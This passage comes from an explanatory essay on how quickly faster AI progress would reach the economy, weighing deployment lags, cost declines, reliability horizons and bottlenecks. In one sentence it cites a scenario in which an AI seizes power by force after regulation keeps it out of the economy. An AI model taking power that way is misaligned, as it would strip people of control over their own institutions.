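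These are also opinions, which the economists formed before most of the AI progress of 2026. The 14% probability they gave the rapid scenario may already be out of date. Their 3.5% forecast for that scenario should be less out of date, because it did not depend on how likely they thought the scenario was. But nobody has yet seen an economy with AI like that, so we can't check that forecast against experience.

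Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made a shorter case for slow change in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). He first argues that a large part of the economy already responds slowly to new technology, especially the parts that governments run or subsidise. As other goods get cheaper, these slow sectors take up a growing share of the economy, which economists call cost disease. If AI makes half the economy grow by 10% a year while the other half grows by 1%, total growth is 5.5%. If the fast half shrinks to a fifth of the economy, total growth drops to 2.8%, even though AI still makes that part grow by 10% a year.

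Cowen's second argument is that human bottlenecks matter more as AI gets more productive. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients would gain little until regulators could approve them faster. This is a readiness argument, and it supports a low pass-through wherever the pace of approvals doesn't depend on AI progress. His first argument is mostly about the size of AI's effect. Slow sectors can keep overall growth modest for decades, but each might still adopt AI a year earlier if AI arrived a year earlier. Cowen has suggested that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual growth. The surveyed economists' forecasts exceed the usual ones by the same amount.

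In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) wrote that we are less than five years into a revolution that could take a century. He suspects that societies are harder to change now than in earlier periods of rapid technological change. He added that most people have gained no very tangible new goods from AI, so they have little reason to welcome the disruption.

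### Whether better AI makes us ready sooner

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that better AI will move the readiness date earlier, because it gives firms and governments more reason to prepare and may be able to do much of the preparing. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI can keep acquiring abilities until it can do everything people can, including managing other AIs. He sees no reason why it couldn't, since developers can pay people to be recorded at work and train the next model on the recordings. If he is right, a shortage of human managers or engineers need not hold AI back for long.

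Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the bottlenecks lie outside the AI, so improving its design won't remove them. A clinical trial takes years no matter how capable the AI that proposed the drug. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan went further and predicted that even fully automating the tasks in most cognitive jobs would not cause a sudden change. He expects people to hand over whatever they can specify as a task and keep doing the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential.

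This view is partly a recommendation. Narayanan calls the human bottleneck a good thing, because it keeps people in control, and he and Kapoor describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction". Their argument is also about what people should let AI do, whereas Theahura's is about what AI will be able to do. But a recommendation is an unreliable forecast, because a company that handed over the in-between work sooner might gain an advantage, which would put pressure on its competitors to follow.

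Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it builds better versions of itself in a repeating cycle. Narayanan repeated this caveat in Seoul, but he doubts that self-improvement would break the pattern, because the AI would still face the same trials, regulations and need for unwritten know-how. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed makes the exception more pressing than it was in 2025, although people still direct that research.

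Most recently, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people can bring the readiness date forward. They reject the idea that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck, but they also criticise those who treat existing institutions as fixed. They think analysis should start by finding a bottleneck and then ask which reforms would ease it, and they have founded a non-profit, STABL, to work on such questions. On this account, making a reform a year earlier could bring AI's economic effects forward by a year, while releasing a model a year earlier might not bring them forward at all.

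Readiness must respond to capability to some degree, because AI progress prompts some of the preparation. Kapoor and colleagues set up STABL because they expect AI to keep improving quickly. OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models, which it could not do before it had models worth using. Even a weak response would matter. If each year of earlier capability brought readiness forward by three months, the 3.3-year head start in the worked example would bring it forward by ten months.

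## The view that better AI shortens the wait

Faster progress could also shorten the deployment lag. A capability that arrived a year early would then affect the economy more than a year early, so pass-through would be above 1. Davidson raised this possibility in his *Takeoff speeds report*. In his extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost completely until an AI seizes power by force.

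Most people who expect the lag to shrink think firms adopt AI slowly because it is still a tool that somebody has to learn to use and fit into the work. They think firms could take on a more capable AI much as they take on a new employee.

### A worker instead of a tool

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thinks AI has had little effect on the economy outside programming because the models can't do most of the work, so firms make little use of them. He called the usual explanation, that technology takes a long time to spread, "cope". He quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who wrote that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants join an economy straight away, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do whatever lets them do this.

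Patel expects such an AI to be much easier for companies to bring in than a new employee. It could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes and pick up what the company's other AI workers had already learned. Employers also struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, but they could run another copy of an AI that had proved itself. Since companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, Patel infers that they would be spending trillions of dollars a year on AI if the models were good enough.

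Patel thinks the main thing the models lack is the ability to learn on the job. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do it. Patel thought the reply missed the difficulty, because the model would have to suit the way that particular laboratory prepares its slides, and the biologist's next small task would need another model. A human assistant learns such things from feedback. Custom training of this sort is part of today's deployment lag, and an AI that learned as people do wouldn't need it.

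In 2024 Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress, argued in *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* that AI would take decades to transform the economy, because steam engines and electric motors had taken at least that long. A commenter replied with the same comparison as above, saying that new technologies take decades to spread but an educated and enterprising immigrant finds a place in years, months or even weeks, so the estimate depends on which of them we compare AI with. The commenter added that AI that could fit in like an immigrant did not exist yet and would probably need a new kind of learning algorithm.

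Another commenter, who runs the website Gwern.net, had been asking artists about decorative initial letters and wondering how many months and thousands of dollars a set would take. Once image generators could draw them adequately, he gave up on the artists that night. He pointed out that artists may spend decades learning to work with new software, while their customers can replace them in minutes. This was an easy case for fast adoption, though, because one person owned the site and an ugly letter would have harmed nobody.

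Immigrants don't always settle in quickly either. A third commenter pointed out that immigrants can soon find odd jobs, but hardly any run an important desk at an investment bank within months. A surgeon who moves abroad usually can't operate until the new country licenses her, however good she is. Countries also take in immigrants gradually, while a company could start millions of copies of an AI at once, which would probably provoke more resistance.

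Even if the comparison holds, it supports a short lag, not one that gets shorter when AI comes early. A short but constant lag still gives a pass-through of only 1.

### Skipping the systems in between

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected developers to turn chatbots into agents and eventually into a "drop-in remote worker", which a company could bring in much as it brings in someone who works from home. Firms would have to make many tedious adjustments to get the best from the weaker systems that came first. Aschenbrenner thought the drop-in worker might arrive before they had finished, in which case AI's economic value would jump. He expected all this soon, and his seminar abstract, on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

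Suppose a model available in 2027 could assess an insurer's claims, but only after the insurer spent eight years rebuilding its records. In 2031 a drop-in AI worker becomes available that can work with the old records and takes a year to deploy, so AI takes over the claims in 2032 instead of 2035. Having the first model a year earlier would not have changed that date, but having the drop-in worker a year earlier would have moved it to 2031. A surprisingly good result from today's systems therefore brings the switch forward only if it means that the drop-in worker is also closer.

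Expecting better AI also gives firms a reason to wait. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to an essay by Patel, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that many employees earn their firms nothing for years while they learn. Few firms put that much effort into teaching an AI, and he thinks this makes sense while the models are improving so quickly. An insurer that expects a drop-in AI worker in four years may never start preparing its records for current models. Rapid progress can therefore delay firms' use of the AI they already have, even if it shortens the wait for AI to change their work.

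### Waiting for costs to fall

Pass-through can exceed 1 only if faster progress shortens the lag for the same piece of work. Faster progress could do this by making AI cheaper. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* points out that an AI that outperforms people is not necessarily cheaper than they are. Firms have little reason to use such an AI until it is cheaper.

Suppose AI can do a task but costs m times as much as a human worker, and its cost halves every h years. Firms have to wait until enough halvings have brought the cost down to the worker's:

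lag = h × log₂(m)

The base-2 logarithm of the margin is the number of times costs must halve. A tenfold margin takes about 3.3 halvings, so the lag is about 10 years if costs halve every three years and about 5 years if they halve every 18 months.

Rafael Latham-Proença (2026) derived this relationship in *Catch-up growth after AI* to estimate how far poor countries will trail behind rich ones. His less technical account, *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (Coefficient Giving, 2026), gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run. An employer in Seattle who pays a worker $65,000 would buy it today. An employer in Lilongwe, Malawi, who pays $2,000 would need the price to fall 25-fold, which takes about fourteen years if it halves every three years. The real wait would be somewhat shorter, because workers on very low pay tend to get less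 done in a year, so their work costs more than their wage suggests.

Applying the formula to the lag in rich countries changes what the margin measures. It becomes how far the first capable AI is from being worth using, instead of how much less favourable costs are in Malawi than in America. Davidson allowed for a similar gap when he wrote that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run. But he generally expected AI to be cheaper than people from the start, because he estimated that computing power comparable to a human brain already cost only about $10 an hour. If he is right, there is often no cost margin to close.

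The margin could also be in quality. If an AI makes ten times as many mistakes as a hospital can tolerate, its error rate has to halve 3.3 times before the hospital will use it. Error rates may halve more slowly than costs, given how little reliability improved in the models that Narayanan's team tested.

Nobody has measured the tenfold margin. Latham-Proença calculated it from a ten-year lag and a three-year halving time, which together imply a margin of about ten. He based the lag mainly on a study of how 25 technologies spread through 139 countries. Poor countries got the internet and personal computers about six years after rich ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. He added a few years because poor countries also use a technology less intensively once they have it.

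Suppose the whole eight-year lag in the worked example is a wait for costs or errors to fall. AI advances 50% faster than forecast, and if costs and errors also fall 50% faster, the lag shrinks from 8 years to 5.3. The capability arrives after 6.7 years, which is 3.3 years early, and the impact arrives after 12 years instead of 18, which is six years early. The pass-through is therefore 1.8. With the same bell curve, the chance of an impact within ten years is 37%, compared with 22% if the lag stays at eight years.

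Faster progress has now cut the entire wait by a third, including the part after the capability arrives. If the lag had been twenty years, it would have shrunk to 13.3 years, and pass-through would have been 3. So someone who expects very slow deployment, but only because AI will be too expensive at first, should react more strongly to news of faster progress than someone who expects quick deployment.

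In Latham-Proença's model, the same fall in costs determines both how quickly rich economies automate and how far poor ones lag behind. He therefore finds a very fast transition in rich countries hard to reconcile with a very long lag in poor ones.

All of this requires progress to stay fast after the capability arrives, because an early arrival does not by itself make the next halving come sooner.

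| What happens to costs or errors | Capability arrives after | Lag | Impact comes after | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast pace throughout | 10 years | 8 years | 18 years | – |
| They keep falling 50% faster than forecast | 6.7 years | 5.3 years | 12 years | 1.8 |
| They fall at the forecast pace once the capability arrives | 6.7 years | 8 years | 14.7 years | 1 |
| Costs start higher because AI came early, then fall at the forecast pace | 6.7 years | 11.3 years | 18 years | 0 |

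The last row describes a capability that developers reached early by using far more computing power on each task. If the price of computing falls on its usual schedule, AI that comes 3.3 years early comes before 3.3 years of price cuts, so firms would start using it when they would have anyway. The cost model can therefore produce a pass-through of either 0 or 1.8, depending on why AI progress was faster than expected. Better algorithms that also make AI cheaper to run would suggest 1.8, and heavier spending on each answer would suggest 0.

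### Delays that better AI may not shorten

Latham-Proença's formula covers only the wait for a machine to become profitable. He acknowledges that it leaves out the time firms need to install machines and reorganise around them, and that it assumes adoption has no fixed costs. He adds that very large profits might make firms hurry, but may do little where power, skills or the machines themselves are scarce.

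Crawford's history includes both kinds of delay. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 burned so much fuel that it was economical only where energy was cheap, such as at coal mines. James Watt and others spread steam power further by building more efficient engines, as the cost model would predict. Electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories, partly because owners had to redesign the whole building around many small motors instead of one large engine, and cheaper motors would not have removed that need.

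If only half of the eight-year lag were a wait for costs to fall, and installation and reorganisation took the other four years regardless, faster progress would cut the lag to 6.7 years. The impact would come after 13.3 years, and pass-through would be 1.4. Pass-through is still above 1 because nothing in this example makes installation and reorganisation take longer.

AI might shorten some of the installation too. One of Crawford's commenters thinks of integration as a certain number of hours of skilled engineering, which a capable AI could do itself. This seems likely for connecting pieces of software, but less likely for negotiating with a trade union.

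People may also insist on checking what AI does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 447*, predicts that machines will do most tasks while people move into monitoring and verifying them. If a doctor has to approve every diagnosis, an AI that produces them ten times as fast mostly adds to the number waiting for her approval. Better AI would shorten this delay only if it made so few mistakes that people agreed to check less or to let another AI do some of the checking.

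Computing power could be scarce even after AI can do everything. In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy with AGI in which growth depends on how fast computing power expands. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for growth to continue, from supplementary work, which doesn't. According to Fortune's (2026) account of his argument, computing power might go to bottleneck work such as mastering fusion energy, leaving large parts of the labour market unchanged. People could therefore keep doing some jobs indefinitely, long after AI became able to do them. The economy could still be transformed, because AI would have taken over the work that growth depends on.

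Physical equipment sets another limit. In Davidson's growth model, even infinite cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if machinery and technology stayed the same. Byrnes is less worried about shortages, arguing in the comments on his 2025 post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* that people or AIs would redesign products around any scarce component, and that solar panels on open land could supply the electricity. A reader replied that the slowest input sets the pace, and that a large redesign involves many sequential steps. This is a good reason to doubt that the lag would shrink towards zero, though steps that start only when the AI arrives wouldn't make the lag longer.

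If laws and organisations wouldn't be ready until a certain date, that date would cap the gain. With a date of year 14 in the worked example, the impact would come two years later than the year 12 it would otherwise reach. The economy would gain four years, and pass-through would be 1.2.

### If slow uptake means missing ability

Patel's argument also gives a reason to question how far the capability date has moved. He writes that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. If firms aren't using AI because it can't do the work, benchmark scores have risen faster than the ability that firms need. Forecasters could then have been badly wrong about the scores but much less wrong about when worker-like AI will arrive.

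In the worked example, benchmarks suggest that AI will arrive 3.3 years early. If only a third of that head start is real, AI able to do the work comes 1.1 years early, and with a pass-through of 1.8, the economy gains about two years. That is less than the 3.3 years it would gain if the benchmarks were right and the lag stayed the same. The shrinking lag makes up for the exaggeration only if more than about 56% of the head start is real.

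Patel is accordingly cautious about dates. In December 2025 he expected AGI in the next decade or two, and described it as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years, and would come through gradual improvements by competing companies. He also admits that he has raised his standard for AGI. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. He now thinks there is more to most jobs than he had realised, and he expects to think so again in 2030.

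His inference from low use to low ability is open to challenge. Mowshowitz thinks today's models would have a transformative effect even if they could never learn on the job, because people would gradually build their work around what the models can do. Narayanan, who disagrees with Mowshowitz about much else, also expects the benefits to keep growing for years without better models. *AGI is Here*, a forum post written when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 were current, suggests that those models' limitations come mostly from their harnesses, the software that connects a model to files and tools. If any of these accounts is right, models can be highly capable and still little used, and the benchmark surprises may mostly reflect real ability.

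Researchers who accept that learning on the job is a weakness of AI disagree about how much it matters. Mowshowitz quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who thought that other weaknesses, such as getting confused or working poorly on their own, were holding the models back on most useful tasks. Tests of long tasks should detect at least some of those weaknesses. Daniel Kokotajlo told Patel that learning on the job was their only serious disagreement. Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to do it by 2032. Kokotajlo gave the same odds for the end of 2028, because he expected AI programmers to speed up the necessary research. If Kokotajlo is right, better scores on programming tests could mean that worker-like AI is closer, even though programming is only a small part of what workers do.

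Revenue is a rough check on Patel's reading. He wrote that AI companies were earning about four orders of magnitude less than they would if their models matched human knowledge workers, whose wages he put at tens of trillions of dollars a year. The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were earning about $30 billion a year. He expected the models to be earning hundreds of billions by 2030, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion by July 2026. If revenue tracks usable ability, as Patel assumes, usable ability was improving quickly. But revenue would also have risen if customers were only catching up with what the models could already do.

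## Do harder tasks take longer to put to use?

Harder work usually takes longer to hand over to AI, because mistakes are more serious and the results are harder to check. Transformative AI will therefore come later than the quick adoption of easy uses would suggest. This delay doesn't by itself cancel the head start from faster AI progress, but the head start could disappear in two situations. AI might have to learn a job by doing it, in which case progress in the laboratory wouldn't bring the necessary skill any sooner. Or an industry might change little until AI masters the last task in a chain.

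### Why harder work waits longer

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Cotra and Narayanan discussed why some AI agents, which take a series of actions on their own, worked well and others didn't. Narayanan thought the consequences of errors explained much of the difference. He found agents that research a question and write a report more useful than agents that shop online, because a reader can ignore a bad paragraph but a wrong purchase wastes money.

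Where errors have serious consequences, users need more reliability, and the measurements in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* give a rough idea of how long that takes to achieve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability but only 25 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon would have to double about two and a half times to match the 50% horizon.

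METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each AI's success rate as tasks get longer. Extending GPT-5's curve shows how many doublings of its horizon it would take to reach other levels of reliability. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 through 2025, according to Cotra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the recent doubling time at 3.6 months, rounded to four months in the table.

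| Success rate the user needs | Doublings needed after 50% | Wait if horizons double every 7 months | Wait if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5 | 17 months | 10 months |
| 95% | 5.2 | 36 months | 21 months |
| 99% | 8.1 | 57 months | 33 months |

An employer who needs 99% reliability waits more than three times as long as one who needs 80%, but faster progress shortens both waits. This part of the deployment lag therefore behaves like the wait for costs to fall and gives a pass-through above 1. The last row is a long extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones, though it expects these horizons to follow a similar trend. Narayanan's team found that reliability improves much more slowly than accuracy, which would make all these waits longer.

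An AI with an average success rate of 50% can still be reliable on some tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that could identify the reliable third in advance could use the AI for those tasks immediately.

Checking adds to the delay. A computer can test code automatically, but a person has to read a legal argument or research plan to judge it. Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think of an agent that could plan a wedding reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell because it triple-checked everything. He said this would be "super convincing", since he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. But he had seen nothing to suggest that computing power alone could make the models of the time that reliable.

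### A lag that grows with difficulty

Suppose a task has difficulty D, measured in the units of AI progress from the worked example, and AI advances p units a year. If the deployment lag rises steadily with difficulty, then:

impact date = D/p + (a + b × D)

Here a is the part of the lag common to all tasks, and b is the extra delay for each unit of difficulty. When p rises from 1 to 1.5, the first term shrinks by D/3 and the bracket stays the same, so the impact comes that many years earlier, however large b is. In the worked example, b is 1 and a is −2, which gives the easier task (4 units) a two-year lag and the harder one (10 units) an eight-year lag. A task of 7 units would have its impact after 12 years at the forecast pace and 9.7 years at the true pace.

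The main risk is using the lag from easy tasks to predict the lag for hard ones. Someone who had watched the easier task spread in two years might expect the harder task to do the same and have its impact after 8.7 years, rather than the actual 14.7. Their estimate would be six years too early, but it would have been six years too early at the forecast pace as well, so they should still make it 3.3 years earlier on learning that AI was progressing faster.

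In the model, deployment can also appear to fall further behind when progress is faster. After ten years at the forecast pace, AI has advanced 10 units and the hardest work it has transformed is at 6. After ten years at the true pace, AI has advanced 15 units and the hardest work it has transformed is at 7.2. The gap is 7.8 units instead of 4, even though every task came into use sooner.

Faster AI progress could lengthen the delay before AI is used for a given task if harder uses depend on the same scarce resource. For example, if the same few specialists have to approve every new use of AI in a hospital, faster progress lengthens their queue, so b rises with the pace of progress.

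Estimates of the wait also depend on how difficulty is measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each tenfold increase in length adds the same difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length had almost no effect on its difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A forecaster who saw AI progress quickly through the easier range and counted each doubling as equal progress would have overestimated the head start. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within that range, so the waits in the table above are even rougher estimates.

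### Skills that AI learns only at work

Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI itself can improve. Like a driverless car, a travel-booking agent has to be used in real conditions before its makers can find out where it fails. That experience takes time to build up, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. He thinks AI can learn to handle unusual cases, so programmers won't always have to write rules for them by hand, but he expects much of that learning to happen inside organisations doing real work.

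Suppose a travel-booking agent needs six years of real bookings before it is good enough. If better laboratory models let a company launch the first version 3.3 years early, the finished agent also arrives 3.3 years early. But if the laboratory progress was all in mathematics and code and didn't improve booking, the first version launches when it would have anyway. Pass-through hasn't technically fallen in that case, because the capability date for booking travel never moved. A forecaster who moved the date 3.3 years earlier because of the mathematics scores would still be wrong by the full 3.3 years.

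Cotra answered that skills might transfer from games, code and simulations, where practice is easy to get, to messy work where it is scarce. She imagined that after ten million attempts at video games, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world tasks, instead of ten million, to become a lawyer or a machine-learning engineer. If a company could collect a million such examples a year, the learning would take four days instead of ten years. With transfer that strong, laboratory progress would shorten the deployment lag, and pass-through would be well above 1. If no skills transferred, the laboratory's head start would not help outside it.

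Narayanan agreed that significant transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or convincing simulations, would count heavily against his view. The most persuasive experiment would be to develop a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client. He was doubtful because of tests like the rock-paper-scissors game he played with each new model, letting the model go first. He won every time, and when he asked why he was so good, models typically answered that he must be skilled at reading robot minds. They failed to account for the fact that players in the real game move at the same time. A newer model, o3-mini, recognized that he was choosing his moves to beat it but still mixed up the turns. He suspected that better reasoning wouldn't make up for this kind of missing context.

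Cotra suspected that the models lacked one or two general abilities, particularly noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples. She thought that if those abilities reached human level, developers might not need huge amounts of real-world data to make AI reliable. Narayanan accepted that the gap between capability and reliability could close quickly. He thought a long wait was most likely, but "not logically required".

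The evidence since then is mixed. METR reported in November 2026 that AI kept improving quickly at tasks a computer can check (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), and according to Faisal, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Developers can train AI on tasks a computer can check by automatically rewarding success, but this is much harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America explains. The models did poorly on tasks of that sort. They failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which Kapoor said didn't surprise him. Skill at checkable tasks clearly doesn't transfer fully to other tasks, but we can't tell from one set of results whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding or is simply further behind.

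METR's earlier work supports the idea that AI's other skills are just further behind. It found that horizons in other fields were growing exponentially at similar rates, though from different levels. If AI's horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in software, that field is about 6.6 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, it would reach today's software horizon in a little over two years. As long as the two rates stay similar, faster progress in software comes with faster progress in the other field, which then reaches any given horizon sooner.

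Events inside AI companies are also relevant to the disagreement. In 2025 Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine finding that AI inside those companies had a team leader's authority, made purchasing decisions and moved large sums of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. Anthropic has since let METR look inside the company, and in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra calls METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. But METR's main finding, that research has sped up, doesn't show that staff defer to AI across the business. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people there still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

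AI research is also a poor test of whether progress transfers to other fields. Developers use their own models on their own work and see every failure, so AI gets something close to the learning inside a real organisation that Narayanan says it needs. We therefore can't infer from fast progress in AI research how well AI would do in a law firm whose clients its developers never meet.

### When output waits for the last task

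Automating some tasks earlier may also achieve little if the work depends on another task that AI still can't do. Suppose a lawyer who drafts complaints spends a third of her time researching the law, a third writing, and a third interviewing the client about what happened. Suppose also that we expect AI to take over the research in year 3, the writing in year 5 and the interviewing in year 12. AI then turns out to be better with documents than we expected, and takes over the research and the writing two years early.

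| What AI does | Complaints per lawyer | Expected date | Date after the surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1.5 times as many | Year 3 | Year 1 |
| Research and writing | 3 times as many | Year 5 | Year 3 |
| Research, writing and questioning | No longer limited by lawyers' time | Year 12 | Year 12 |

The number of complaints each lawyer can produce is inversely proportional to the share of the work she still does, so it triples when she does a third of the work. How much of a speedup in AI progress reaches the economy depends on how large an effect we are waiting for. Tripled output arrives two years early, so the whole speedup reaches the economy. A tenfold increase has to wait until AI questions clients, and faster AI progress doesn't make that happen sooner. Since transformative AI means a very large effect, it is the kind of impact most likely to wait until the last task is automated.

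How much work AI leaves to people matters as much as whether it leaves any. If questioning clients took 5% of the lawyer's time, AI could raise her output twentyfold by doing the rest, so a tenfold increase would come as soon as AI could do that work. Firms can also redesign the work. Hers could replace most interviews with a questionnaire, which would suit some clients badly but save her a great deal of time. Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work applies here, because the economy might be transformed while legal complaints remained slow to prepare.

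Narayanan similarly told Cotra that jobs are bundles of tasks, and that when AI takes over some of them, employers quickly redefine the job around the rest. He expects the same to happen with running a company. On this view, there is usually another human task that limits output. But that task may be smaller than the last, and output can jump each time AI takes over a large one.

Bottlenecks can limit how much faster work speeds up AI research overall. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much because research has many potential bottlenecks. Cotra tried to calculate this difference at Anthropic, using METR's estimate of a doubled pace.

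Capabilities depend on both better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods are improving faster, she reasons, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. She assumes these matter equally, so that the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour, and labour has to become four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She therefore guessed that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, which on her account has only doubled the overall pace. Staff told METR informally that AI made them about twelve times as fast.

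Cotra's square-root formula, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, puts no ceiling on what extra labour can achieve. A stricter model would have researchers spend half their time thinking and coding, and the other half waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up:

speed of discovery = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5)

Here L is the speed-up in labour. A tenfold speed-up makes discovery 1.8 times as fast, compared with 3.2 times under Cotra's formula, and even instant labour would only double its speed. Better methods would then arrive no faster than the very bottom of Cotra's range. If her reading of the Anthropic evidence is right, experiments have probably not limited discovery so strictly. But METR's range for overall progress is too wide to rule out the stricter model.

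### Is the gap between tests and use widening?

If test scores are pulling away from usable work, some of the apparent head start isn't real.

The gap in reliability looks fairly steady. METR says its 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. The 80% horizon rose more than sevenfold in nine months, from 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to just over three hours for the Mythos preview in May 2026. The comparison is approximate because METR enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements.

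Passing a test is also easier than producing work that an expert will accept. METR (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults that counts a repair as correct if it passes automatic tests. Four maintainers of the software projects reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models and 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved 68% of the human repairs. After adjusting the AI results for this strictness, METR still found that maintainers would reject about half the AI repairs that passed the tests.

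The study also measured whether the gap was growing. A positive number in the last column means test scores rose faster than maintainers' approval.

| Models or project | Average gap, in percentage points | Yearly change in the gap (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | +9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that were the best available when released | 20.6 | +4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn project only | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
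| Sphinx project only | 23.3 | +21.4 (7.6) |

It is well established that a gap exists, but not whether it is widening or narrowing. METR itself calls the evidence for widening weak. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025. The AIs also had only one attempt each, while human programmers normally revise their work after comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems.

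Test scores and usable work can improve at different times. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of repairs that maintainers would accept hardly changed, but many repairs that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality, such as style and the project's own standards. The next model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, mainly improved code quality. Counting only usable repairs would have missed the first advance, even though it prepared the way for the second.

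METR's trials with human programmers suggest that better models help their users, at least on well-defined work. In early 2025, when the best models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified problems by themselves, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

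Everyone in this pilot worked with AI, so it can't show how far the earlier slowdown has reversed. The task was also easy to score, because anyone can measure a program's running time. But the participants got much more done with the better model within a single day, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress on tests never reaches users.

The evidence from ordinary office work is less encouraging. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is a single measurement at one small organisation, so it shows a gap but not whether that gap is narrowing or widening.

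The writer Ramez Naam makes the strongest claim that the gap is widening. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's success on their internal work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. His numbers imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted.

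The twelve-minute figure is compatible with OpenAI's announcement that its "research intern" can carry out tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI can succeed at some well-defined multi-day tasks and still fail more than a fifth of the time on ordinary requests that take 15 minutes.

Some of Naam's gap probably comes from how the two sides measure time. METR times people who are new to a project, and says they take longer than professionals who already know it. A job that takes a newcomer two hours might take an OpenAI engineer 20 minutes, which would make the internal horizon look shorter even if the AI did equally well on both. Naam also had to convert scores on Epoch's index into horizons, and the horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons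 2.3 times too long or too short. None of this seems enough to explain a factor of 33.

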